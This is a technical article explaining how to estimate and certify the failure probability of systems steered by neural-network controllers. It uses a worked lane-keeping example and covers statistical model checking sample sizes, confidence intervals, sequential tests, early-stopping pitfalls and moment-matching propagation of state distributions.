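# Probabilistic safety verification of neural-network-controlled systems: repeated simulation and propagated state distributions

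## What does it mean for a neural-network-controlled system to be probably safe?

Probabilistic safety verification calculates how likely a partly random system is to enter a state that its designers want it never to enter, such as a collision or a fall. This is harder when a neural network controls the system. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples or get a high score. Engineers normally check safety-critical software against a specification, but they rarely have a complete one for a trained network. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Its original controller looks up the best turn in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, which are too large for older aircraft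 computers. An alternative design replaces the tables with 45 neural networks that fit into about 3 megabytes, but nobody had proved that those networks prevent every collision. Aviation requirements apply to the system as a whole and require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight.

### The closed loop

A network on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. Its output is a command, and whether the command was a good one depends on where the vehicle ends up, which in turn determines the network's next input. Yet most work on verifying neural networks concerns single calls, such as the classification of one image, as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*. For a controller, the thing to verify is the closed loop: the controller and the system it steers, taken together. In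 discrete time one can write it as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) + w(t).

Here x(t) is the state at step t, a list of numbers such as position, speed and angle. The trained network π turns the state into an action, f gives what the next state would be without noise, and w(t) is a random disturbance. Training is over, so π stays fixed.

Randomness can enter through the initial state, disturbances during the motion, and the sensors. All three appear in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026), which trained networks in simulation to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor, then ran them on real hardware. The paper draws the starting state at random from a region and adds a random sequence of disturbances, which can represent modelling errors, outside pushes, sensor noise or actuator faults. Sensor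 noise is harder to fit into the formula than a gust of wind, because it passes through the network before it affects the motion. The usual solution is to add the sensor's current error to the state as an extra component and redraw it at every step.

### A running example

It helps to have a loop small enough to work by hand. Take a single number x, say the distance of a vehicle from the centre of its lane, and the controller

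π(x) = −0.5·clip(x, −1, 1).

The clip function leaves any number between −1 and 1 alone and replaces anything outside that range by the nearer limit. This controller really is a neural network, if a tiny one. The standard building block of many networks, including those in ACAS Xu, is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of these units are enough:

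clip(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x−1) − 1.

A few values confirm the formula.

| x | ReLU(x+1) | ReLU(x−1) | clip(x) | π(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

The system is x(t+1) = x(t) + π(x(t)) + w(t). It starts at x(0) = 0, and each w(t) is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The state is unsafe when |x| exceeds 1. Safety is required over a horizon of 10 time steps.

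Inside the lane the loop is simpler than it looks. When x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x+1) equals x+1 and ReLU(x−1) equals 0, so clip(x) = x and π(x) = −0.5x. The update becomes

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t).

The linear formula is exact up to and including the step at which x first leaves the lane, because the state before that step was still inside. Clipping matters only after that, when the offset is beyond 1 and the controller corrects by a fixed 0.5 instead of half the offset. Whether and when a run first fails is therefore the same for the network and the linear formula, so we can calculate the right answer and compare other methods against it, which we can't do for real controllers.

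### Failure within the horizon, and failure at one step

Calling a system "probably safe" means claiming that its failure probability is below a chosen threshold. The failure probability is the probability that the state is unsafe at least once within the horizon. Its complement is the safety probability. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) defines this as the probability that the system remains in its safe region throughout the required time.

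The failure probability, which is the chance that a run is unsafe at any step, is easy to confuse with the chance of being unsafe at one given step. Suppose that a vehicle has a 1% chance of being out of its lane at each of ten steps. The failure probability is 1% if the same runs are outside every time, but 10% if no run is outside more than once, so the per-step probabilities alone do not determine it.

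In the running example, x(10) has a standard deviation of about 0.231. The edge of the lane is therefore 4.33 standard deviations from the centre, and the probability of being outside at step 10 is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The probability of failure over the ten steps is about eight times as large, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, or roughly one run in 8,000. A run that leaves the lane has failed even if it returns, and it is nearly always back inside one step later, so checking only step 10 misses most failures.

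*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a "bounded reachability probability" from an "instantaneous reward". The first is the chance that a run enters a given set within c steps. The second is the expected value of some quantity at exactly step c. If that quantity is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, its expected value is the probability of being unsafe at step c.

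The horizon has to be finite here. From anywhere in the lane, the next disturbance has a probability of at least 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ of pushing x outside, which is the chance of a disturbance larger than five standard deviations, so over unlimited time x leaves the lane with probability 1. For continuous dynamics and disturbances that range over a bounded set, Wu and colleagues prove that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, meaning a set that no possible disturbance can push the state out of. With additive normal noise, no bounded region contains such a set.

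### Why worst-case reachable sets often help little

An older way to prove safety, which needs no probabilities, is to compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the loop can reach and check that it contains no unsafe state. Clavière and colleagues applied this method to ACAS Xu. In their model, the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, nothing is random, and a collision means coming within 500 feet. A successful proof gives a stronger guarantee than any probability because it covers every starting state in the model.

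Checking safety with the reachable set fails when noise is unbounded, because a good controller and a terrible one get the same verdict. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) gives the simplest case, a state that changes only by the addition of normal noise. A normal variable can take any value, so the reachable set is the entire space. The same problem occurs in continuous time. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (Jafarpour, Liu and Chen, 2024) notes that a state driven by pure Brownian motion can be anywhere after any positive time.

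One could cap the size of each disturbance in the running example at 0.6, which is three standard deviations. The worst case is then a full push in the same direction at every step, which takes x from 0 to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05. A worst-case analysis therefore classifies the system as unsafe from step 3 onwards. But an exit at step 3 needs three near-maximal pushes in a row, all in the same direction, and the probability of that is below one in a million. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) object in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that earlier reachability work flags states as reachable without indicating how likely they are, so one extremely improbable path is enough to mark the whole system unsafe.

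The cap is also hard to justify. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) states that disturbances rarely have known bounds in practice, and that potentially unbounded errors arise naturally when a controller relies on a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the state from noisy measurements. Real gusts have finite strength, but their physical limit may be unknown, or so high that a worst-case set built on it is useless.

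Liu and colleagues replace the worst-case set with a probabilistic reachable set, which takes likelihood into account: it contains the state at time t with at least a given probability, such as 99.9%. This guarantee covers only one time step, so the probability that the state stays within all ten sets over ten steps may be below 99.9%.

### Sampling trajectories or following the distribution

The most direct way to find a failure probability is to simulate the system many times. Each run draws a starting state and the noise, follows the closed loop to the horizon and records whether the state was ever unsafe. The share of runs that failed is the estimate. Statistical model checking is this procedure together with a statement of confidence in the result. Because it counts failures over whole trajectories, it estimates the failure probability directly, and the network can remain a black box.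 In the version by Gros and colleagues that Mazouni and colleagues review, the network only supplies the action at each step of an executable model. Simulation also needs little memory, because it stores only the current state and the next one. But rare failures take very many runs to measure. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, give the example of estimating a probability around 10⁻⁹, the order of magnitude in the aviation requirement, to within 10⁻¹⁰, where the number of runs "explodes".

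The alternative is to stop following individual runs and follow the state distribution, the probability distribution of the state at one time step. Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, write the exact update in two operations. The first is a pushforward: if x has a given distribution, the pushforward under a function f is the distribution of f(x). To find the probability it gives to some set, one looks up the probability of all the points that f sends there. The second operation adds the noise, which mathematically is a convolution and in effect blurs the distribution. (In their notation f already includes the controller.)

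In the running example, the distribution begins as a single point at 0. The noiseless part of the loop leaves it there, and the noise spreads it into a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2. At the next step, the pushforward halves every distance inside the lane but moves the tiny tails beyond ±1 inwards by 0.5. The noise then blurs the result again, and the distribution is no longer quite normal. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable with more dimensions and more units. Adams and colleagues stress that a closed form for the update generally can't be obtained even when all the distributions involved are known, so practical methods approximate it. These methods also produce one distribution per step, which does not directly give the failure probability over the horizon.

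### What kind of claim the answer is

Suppose somebody reports a number for the running example. It could be any of these:

- The failure probability is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.
- With 95% confidence, the failure probability is at most 10⁻³.
- The failure probability is roughly 10⁻⁴.

The opening claim is a bound that is guaranteed to hold if the model is correct. If the real wind is stronger than the model assumes, the bound still holds for the modeled system but may not hold for the real one. Katz and colleagues obtain bounds of this type by dividing the state space into cells and, wherever the network might choose several actions within one cell, assuming the most dangerous one.

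The claim with 95% confidence contains two probabilities. The 10⁻³ is an upper bound on the probability of a violation in a future run of the vehicle. The 95% is the confidence level, which means that if the statistical procedure were repeated with new random simulations, its answer would be correct at least 95% of the time. Curcio and colleagues state the general form as follows: with confidence at least 1−δ, the probability of a violation is at most ε. Running more simulations can shrink δ without making the vehicle any safer.

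"Roughly 10⁻⁴" is an estimate without a guarantee. It may be accurate, but nothing limits how wrong it can be. Someone who simulates the running example 1,000 times has about an 88% chance of seeing no failure, and could then report a failure probability of zero. Some estimates look like guarantees. Many tools for statistical model checking compute their confidence intervals from the central limit theorem, which is only an approximation for any finite number of runs. Budde and colleagues show that, for some true probabilities, such intervals are wrong more often than the stated confidence level allows. They call a procedure "sound" only if it reaches that level for every true probability, not just on average. A method that computes bounds is likewise sound if its stated guarantee always holds.

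The kind of safety claim depends on more than the choice between simulating the system and propagating its state distribution. Finitely many random runs of a black box can at best support a bound that holds with a stated confidence. A propagated distribution can give a bound that holds with certainty, but only if someone has also bounded the approximation error. Without that error bound, the result is an estimate. Adams and colleagues observe that common techniques such as moment matching, which carries forward only summary quantities like the mean and variance, often lack formal guarantees.

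## How many simulations does statistical model checking need?

Statistical model checking records only whether each simulation stayed safe up to the horizon or failed. If f out of k runs fail, the estimate of the failure probability p is f/k. The remaining statistical question is how far f/k can be from p.

This is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from k tosses. The vehicle and the network affect it only through p, so the formulas below are the same whether the system has one state variable or a thousand. They assume that the runs are independent and that the simulator draws starting states and noise from the distribution the safety claim is about.

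### The Okamoto bound

Suppose we want f/k to be within ε of p, and we accept a probability δ of being wrong. (For a confidence level of 95%, δ is 0.05.) Okamoto proved in 1959 that

P(f/k − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2kε²).

Many authors call this the Hoeffding bound, after a later and more general inequality. To prove it, let X be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a safe one, and pick any λ > 0. The estimate is too high by at least ε exactly when e^(λ·sum of (X − p)) is at least e^(λkε). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level. The runs are independent, so the average here is a product of k equal factors. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) because X lies between 0 and 1, so the probability is at most e^(kλ²/8 − λkε). This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2kε²).

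The same bound holds for estimates that are too low. Allowing each kind of error a probability of δ/2 gives e^(−2kε²) ≤ δ/2, and taking logarithms gives

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, Budde and colleagues get 18,445 runs. Halving ε takes four times as many runs, while going from 95% to 99.9% confidence only about doubles the number.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

The Okamoto bound ignores the fact that the number of failures varies much less when failures are rare. The Clopper-Pearson interval takes this into account by using the exact binomial distribution of f. Its upper end is the largest p at which f or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least δ/2. Its lower end is the smallest p at which f or more failures would still have that probability. As a formula, the interval is

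[B(δ/2; f, k−f+1), B(1−δ/2; f+1, k−f)],

where B(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q. With no failures the lower end is 0, and if every run fails the upper end is 1.

The interval is sound, meaning that it misses p with probability at most δ, whatever p is. It lies entirely below p only if f is so low that the probability of a count that low or lower is under δ/2, and it lies entirely above p only if f is so high that the probability of a count that high or higher is under δ/2.

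In the running example, 100,000 runs produce about 12 failures. With exactly 12, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval goes from about 0.6 to 2.1 in 10,000. The Okamoto interval from the same runs goes from 0 to 44 in 10,000, so its upper end is about twenty times as high.

Someone who has to choose k in advance can't know how many runs will fail. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) proved in *What Are the Odds?* that the Clopper-Pearson interval is widest when exactly half the runs fail, so a k that suffices in that case always suffices. Budde and colleagues use this result to calculate that 95% confidence and ε = 0.01 require at most 9,701 runs, a little over half the Okamoto number. They recommend Clopper-Pearson for estimating probabilities and advise against Okamoto.

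### Testing against a threshold

Often the question is only whether p is below some threshold. Any sound interval for p gives a test whose answer is "yes" if the whole interval is below the threshold, "no" if the whole interval is above it, and "unknown" otherwise.

The sequential probability ratio test is designed to check whether the failure probability p is below a threshold, without fixing the number of runs in advance. It compares two values of p, one on each side of the threshold. The range between them is the indifference region, where either answer is acceptable. For example, the threshold could be 0.001 and the indifference region 0.0005 to 0.0015. After each run, the test divides the probability of the results so far if p were 0.0005 by their probability if p were 0.0015. A safe run multiplies this ratio by about 1.001, and a failed run divides it by 3. The test accepts the system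 when the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/20.

The ratio reaches 20 after 2,993 safe runs in a row, and each failure adds about 1,100 to the number of runs needed. For the running example, the test would need roughly 3,450 runs on average. The ratio can be checked after every run because, if p really is 0.0015, the probability that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20.

The indifference region weakens the claim, though, because a system with a failure probability of 0.0012 may pass. Budde and colleagues call the test sound provided that the region is understood to play the same role as ε does for an interval. If 0.001 is a hard limit, the whole region has to lie below it.

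### Many tools used unsound methods

The usual textbook interval, the Wald interval, is f/k plus or minus a multiple of the estimated standard error. It relies on the central limit theorem and is unreliable when failures are rare. If no run fails, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the point 0. In the running example, 1,000 runs usually produce no failures, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 12% of the time. Budde and colleagues found a similar problem when estimating an expected reward that depends on a rare outcome. After 500 runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value in only about 39% of repetitions.

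Budde and colleagues also surveyed the default methods of eleven tools for statistical model checking. Eight of the tools could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs. Five of those used a sound method, though three of the five used the wasteful Okamoto bound. Ten tools could determine the number of runs from a precision set by the user, but only two of them did so soundly, both with the Okamoto bound. Some tools offer better methods as options. Budde and colleagues built their own recommendations into one of the tools, MODES.

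### What drives the number of runs

The best possible result for safety is that no run fails. If the failure probability is p, the probability that all k runs are safe is (1 − p)^k. Certifying with 95% confidence that p is below a limit ε requires enough safe runs to bring this probability down to 0.05 when p = ε, which is about 3/ε runs. The whole 5% error probability can be assigned to the upper bound on p, because no lower bound is needed.

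| Claim at 95% confidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| Any probability to within ±0.01, Okamoto | 18,445 |
| Any probability to within ±0.01, Clopper-Pearson | at most 9,701 |
| Failure probability below 0.01, no failures seen | 299 |
| Failure probability below 0.001, no failures seen | 2,995 |
| Failure probability below one in a million, no failures seen | about 3 million |
| The running example's failure probability to within 10% of its value | about 3.2 million |

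A system can be safe enough and still fail the zero-failure test. The running example's failure probability is about one eighth of the 0.001 limit, but it still has a 30% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 runs. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 runs, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. The tester has to choose the plan before looking at the results.

The last row of the table needs so many runs because 10% of a small probability is a very small error. Relative precision depends on the number of *failures* seen. If N runs fail, random variation in that number is about √N, so an error of at most 10% at 95% confidence takes about 384 failures. When about one run in 8,000 fails, that means about 3.2 million runs. This figure assumes failures are already known to be rare. Without that knowledge, planning for the same absolute error of 0.000012 takes about 6.7 billion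 runs with Clopper-Pearson and 12.8 billion with Okamoto. Importance sampling and splitting are designed to reduce these numbers by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change.

The number of state variables and the size of the network don't appear in any of these calculations. They affect only how long each run takes. Because the runs are independent, they can be split among processors, and a thousand processors finish nearly a thousand times sooner than one.

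A certificate covers one controller and one distribution of starting states. If the network is retrained, the old runs are no evidence about the new one. A new distribution of starting states or stronger wind also calls for new runs. Even without such changes, a certificate that bounds the average failure probability over random starts doesn't bound it for each start. The average could be 0.1% even if the system always failed from one thousandth of the starting region and never failed from the rest.

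To find such corners, one can divide the starting region into cells and test each one. Suppose there are 100 cells, and the probability of an unsafe run must be shown to be below 0.001 in each. For 95% confidence in all the results together, the 5% error probability can be divided equally among the cells, which gives each 0.0005. Each cell then needs 7,598 runs, all of them safe, or about 760,000 in total.

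### What studies of neural controllers needed

Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied Clopper-Pearson calculations to three neural controllers. One was for the mountain-car problem, in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The controller's network had layers of 25 and 15 neurons. The car's initial position and speed were random, and the algorithm tested whether the probability of reaching the top within a time limit was below a threshold. It added runs in batches until the evidence reached the required level. Zarei and colleagues repeated this procedure 100 times for each setting and reported the average number of runs.

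| Time limit (s) | Threshold | Runs at 99% | Runs at 95% | Probability of reaching the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 34 | 21 | below threshold |
| 4 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 5.4 | below threshold |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | below threshold |
| 7 | 0.3 | 120 | 53 | above threshold |
| 7 | 0.6 | 35 | 21 | below threshold |
| 7 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.0 | below threshold |
| 10 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 | above threshold |
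| 10 | 0.6 | 24 | 16 | above threshold |
| 10 | 0.9 | 160 | 72 | below threshold |

Two simulations can be enough when the true probability is far from the threshold. If the car had a 90% chance of reaching the top, it would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 90%. The rows that needed many simulations are those where the true probability is close to the threshold.

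The walking robot was a much bigger system. Its network had two layers of 400 neurons, which Zarei and colleagues thought the exhaustive verification tools of the time could not handle. The property combined the distance walked with requirements that the robot not fall, drift sideways or tilt too far.

| Distance setting | Threshold | Runs at 99% | Runs at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.02 | 74 | 44 |
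| 2.4 | 0.12 | 42 | 21 |
| 2.4 | 0.20 | 13 | 6.7 |
| 3.0 | 0.02 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 3.0 | 0.12 | 140 | 70 |
| 3.0 | 0.20 | 160 | 100 |

(The table leaves out the verdicts because they don't fit the property as the paper words it. They would make the robot more likely to walk the longer distance than the shorter one.)

The robot needed about as many runs as the car despite its far larger network, as the theory predicts. But this shows little about safety certification, where the thresholds are thousands of times smaller and run time matters. In the third study, of a controller that levitates a magnet, 330 runs took 55 seconds on a desktop computer. At that speed, 3 million runs would take about six days, and the 3 billion needed for a bound of 10⁻⁹ per run would take nearly 16 years.

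The version by Gros and colleagues is called deep statistical model checking. Its executable model is a Markov decision process, which specifies the probabilities of each action's outcomes but leaves the choice of action to the network. Repeating the estimate from every position on a map produces a heat map of failure probabilities, which can reveal places where a controller with a good average score usually crashes.

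Two applications from 2026 built statistical checks into training. Curcio and colleagues required a failure probability of at most 1% with 99% confidence for their cart-pole and quadrotor controllers, counting a run as failed if it broke a safety constraint or fell short of a promised level of performance. By the zero-failure rule, this takes 459 runs without a failure. The four quadrotor controllers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for comparison didn't meet this modest standard, violating a safety constraint in between 5% and 48% of runs on the smaller of two starting regions. Curcio and colleagues added the failed scenarios to the training set whenever a check of their own controller failed, then trained it further and restarted the check from zero.

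In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. They proved that the system remains stable and within its constraints as long as the network's output stays very close to the optimal one throughout the run. They then used simulation to test whether this condition holds for at least 90% of starting states, at a confidence level of 99.999%. The network stayed close enough in 90.95% of 100,000 runs. From this result, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 90.17%, and the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the measured variance, gives 90.47%. Clopper-Pearson would give about 90.56%. In the tests with only 10,000 runs, the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds were both below 90%.

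The controller was much safer in simulation than the 90% figure suggests. Yu and colleagues also simulated it from 500,000 starting states and saw no constraint violations. By the zero-failure rule, the probability of a violation is therefore below 0.0023% at the same confidence level. Staying close to the optimal controller is sufficient for safety, but evidently not necessary. Counting violations directly gives a much stronger result here, but that result covers only the time simulated, whereas the proof covers stability for all time.

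### Why stopping early can break the guarantee

Budde and colleagues warn that it is unsound to recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, even if each individual interval is sound. This is because the interval's width depends on the same random outcomes as the estimate. When the true failure probability is small, observing too few failures by chance makes the interval both too low and narrow, so the simulation stops just when the estimate is wrong.

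Suppose the true failure probability is 2.1%, and we run simulations until the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has a half-width of at most 0.01. If none of the first 183 runs fails, we stop with an interval that ends just under 2% and so misses the true value. The chance of this is about 2.1%. If one of those runs fails and there are no further failures, we stop at about run 276, again with an interval that ends too low, which adds 1.1%. Stopping with two failures at about run 347 adds another 1.0%. The probability of an interval that is too low is therefore about 4.2%, compared with at most 2.5% when the number of runs is fixed in advance.

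Zarei and colleagues' algorithm has the same structure. After each batch, it calculates how surprising the current count would be if the true probability were equal to the threshold, and it stops once the count is surprising enough. They state a theorem that the answer is correct with at least the required probability whenever the true probability differs from the threshold, and they cite earlier work for the proof.

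The theorem can't be right in that generality. If the threshold is 0.5 and the true probability is very slightly above it, the runs behave almost exactly like tosses of a fair coin. By the law of the iterated logarithm, random fluctuations in a fair coin's tosses will eventually look statistically significant at any fixed level, so the algorithm will stop, and by symmetry it is equally likely to stop on either side. As the true probability approaches the threshold, the chance of a wrong answer therefore approaches one half, however small an error probability the user asked for.

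The problem is harmless far from the threshold, which is probably why it barely shows in the experiments. The clearest hint is in the magnet study, where only 92 of 100 repetitions agreed with the majority in a case that took 120 runs on average, against a target of 95%. This is weak evidence, and the mathematical argument doesn't depend on it. With a true error rate of 5%, a result at least this bad would still occur about 13% of the time.

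One sound alternative is to fix k in advance. Another is to make the required level stricter at every look, for example α/2 at the first, α/6 at the second and α/12 at the third, so that these levels never add up to more than the total permitted error α. Budde and colleagues also describe a two-step method. A pilot batch uses part of the permitted error to give a rough interval, and the worst case within that interval determines the size of the main batch. In the running example, a pilot of 100,000 runs with 12 failures would put p below 2.4 in 10,000 at 99% confidence. Estimating p to within 0.000012 with the remaining 4% of permitted error would then take roughly 7 million new runs instead of 6.7 billion.

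Yu and colleagues allow repeated checks on growing samples, but they count a pass only if a fresh, independent sample confirms it. The guarantee depends on this confirmation, which is done once per candidate network.

Retraining creates a subtler version of the same problem. Suppose a training process produces 50 candidate networks, all with a failure probability just above 1%, and tests each one with 459 runs. Each has nearly a 1% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one unsafe network passes is about 39%. The 99% confidence applies to each test, not to the whole search. Dividing the permitted error by 50 corrects for this and raises the number of runs per test only from 459 to 848.

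### Getting more out of each run

Recording only whether a run was safe discards information about how close it came to being unsafe. In the running example, a run that reached |x| = 0.98 and one that never got past 0.3 both count as safe. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) instead records the smallest margin of safety over the whole run. For example, a car whose closest distance to a wall is one metre has a margin of 1, and a car that crashes has a margin of zero or less.

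They then summarize the distribution of margins with a risk measure. Value-at-risk at the 99% level is the margin that 99% of runs achieve, and conditional value-at-risk is the average margin over the runs that fall short of it. These measures help in choosing between controllers that all passed. They also help when the real system differs from the simulator. If its trajectories stay close to the simulated ones, Cleaveland and colleagues can bound how much the risk increases, which a count of failures alone doesn't allow.

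Recording margins requires no extra runs. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which Budde and colleagues recommend for expected rewards, bounds the error of an entire distribution curve with the same formula that Okamoto's bound gives for one probability. So with 95% confidence, 18,445 runs give the probability of falling below any given margin to within 0.01, for all margins simultaneously.

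Conformal prediction instead ranks the runs by their margins. Out of 1,000 independent runs, each is equally likely to have the smallest margin, so the chance that the thousandth run has a smaller margin than all 999 before it is at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the distribution. This takes fewer runs than the 2,995 of the zero-failure rule, but the guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the sets of 999 runs that could have been drawn. After an unlucky set, the risk for the next run can be much higher. Neither method describes the distribution beyond the worst margin seen, so very rare failures still require very many runs or additional assumptions.

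A more ambitious method is to estimate the probability of each step and calculate the overall probability from these estimates. Suppose that failure requires four successive steps, each with a probability of 0.1. On average, one run in 10,000 then fails, and estimating this probability to within 10% takes about 3.8 million complete runs. If the simulator can start from any intermediate state, about 14,000 samples of each step are enough, or about 55,000 in total.

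Meggendorfer and colleagues improved this kind of learning for finite-state models whose possible transitions are known but whose transition probabilities are not. Better confidence intervals alone reduced the number of samples by a factor of about 1.3. The larger gains came from skipping unnecessary estimates, such as those for transitions that can't affect the property being checked. On nine test problems, the combined improvements achieved the same precision as the previous method with between 2 and 134 times fewer samples. In the best case, the number fell from 61,140 to 455.

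Those factors compare one way of learning a model with another, not with plain counting of failures, and the precision was often poor. In one problem the final interval was 0.91 wide, which barely narrows the possible range of 0 to 1. The combined method also used the Wilson score interval with continuity correction. Meggendorfer and colleagues considered this interval sound, but Budde and colleagues, who include all three of them, later classified it as unsound for high confidence levels and extreme probabilities. Clopper-Pearson performed almost identically, so it could replace the Wilson interval with little loss.

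The main obstacle for a neural controller is that the state is continuous, so there is no finite list of transitions to learn. An analyst first has to divide the state space into cells, but two states in the same cell can have different chances of failure.

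## How is a probability distribution pushed through a neural-network control loop?

An analyst who knows the system's equations and the network's parameters doesn't have to estimate transition probabilities from samples. The state distribution at each step follows from the one before. Write g(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the noiseless part of the closed loop. In terms of probability densities, the exact update (a pushforward under g, then a convolution with the noise) is

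p(t+1, y) = ∫ q(y − g(x)) · p(t, x) dx,

where p(t, x) is the density of the state at step t and q is the density of the noise. Each possible current state x contributes its own density times the density of a disturbance that would carry g(x) to y. Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification*, call this the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation.

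### Why the exact update has no closed form

If g is linear, a normal distribution stays normal, so a mean and a variance describe it completely. The running example behaves this way inside the lane, where g halves x. Each step therefore divides the variance by 4, and the noise then adds 0.04. Starting from x(0) = 0, the variance before any exit is 0.04 after one step, 0.05 after two and 0.0525 after three, and it tends to 0.0533.

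A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the difficulty in propagating a distribution through it comes from the bends between the pieces. Suppose x instead starts from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, so that half the probability lies on each side of x = 1, where the controller saturates. Half of these states are already unsafe, so this example tests only the update, not the safety of the vehicle. The function g halves x when x is below 1 and subtracts 0.5 from it when x is above 1. The pushforward therefore consists of the left half of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 and the right half of one with standard deviation 0.2, meeting at their shared mean of 0.5.

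Adding noise smooths the join, and the resulting density can still be written using the normal distribution function. But the next step cuts that density at ±1 again, and adding noise then requires integrating the previous step's formula. Each further step adds another nested integral. Larger networks also have many more bends. Kuang and Lin (2026) point out in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* that evaluating a network's pushforward exactly is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for every network.

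With one state variable, a computer can evaluate the integral on a fine grid. But at 100 grid points per variable, four variables need 100 million points and six need a trillion. The approximations below avoid such a grid by keeping less information about the distribution. None of them alone bounds the error in the failure probability. The next section explains the additional work needed to get certified error bounds.

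### Moment matching

Moment matching replaces the true distribution with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. (The covariance is a table of the variances and of how the variables vary together.) In a neural network, this happens one layer at a time. The linear part of a layer multiplies its input by a matrix A and adds a vector b, which turns a mean μ into Aμ + b and a covariance Σ into AΣAᵀ. The activation function then needs its own formulas. For a ReLU whose input is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the output mean as

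μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ is its density. A similar formula gives the variance. The method then treats the layer's output as normal and moves on to the next layer.

When the initial distribution has mean 1, the calculation can be done by hand. For any x above −1, the noiseless update is g(x) = 0.5x + 0.5·ReLU(x − 1). The input to this ReLU has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, so its output has mean 0.080 and variance 0.0136, and its covariance with x is 0.02. The mean of g(x) is therefore 0.5 + 0.040 = 0.540. Its variance is 0.25·0.04 + 0.25·0.0136 + 0.5·0.02 = 0.0234, so its standard deviation is 0.153.

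The mean and variance are both correct, but a normal distribution with these moments has the wrong tails. It puts a probability of 0.0013 above 1. The true probability is 0.0062, because g(x) exceeds 1 whenever x exceeds 1.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of x. The normal distribution therefore understates the upper tail almost fivefold. It overstates the lower tail, putting 0.013 below 0.2, where the true probability is 0.0013. Multiplying every result by a fixed safety factor would not be a good remedy, since the error depends on where the unsafe states are.

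Ignoring the covariance between the state and the action can cause large errors in a closed loop. Inside the lane, the controller subtracts half of x from x, so the variance changes from v to 0.25v + 0.04. Treating x and the action as independent would add their variances and give 1.25v + 0.04. After ten steps, the standard deviation would be 1.15 instead of 0.23, and a controller that keeps the vehicle in its lane would appear to drive it out. Kuang and Lin derived exact formulas for layers with a bypass, a direct connection that adds a linear function of the layer's input to its output. *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2025), also by Kuang and Lin, uses the bypass to carry the state through the network unchanged, which gives the covariance between the network's input and output.

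Moment matching is cheap, because a layer with n units needs about n² covariances and no samples. For a network with a single hidden layer, the mean and covariance are exact, as *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) also shows for ReLU units. With more layers, they can be wrong as well. In one of Kuang and Lin's counterexamples, a hidden unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next unit switches on only if it receives more than 3. It never switches on. But the matched normal distribution has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which gives a value above 3 a probability of 2.3%. (Some methods for very wide networks also carry higher-order summaries called cumulants.)

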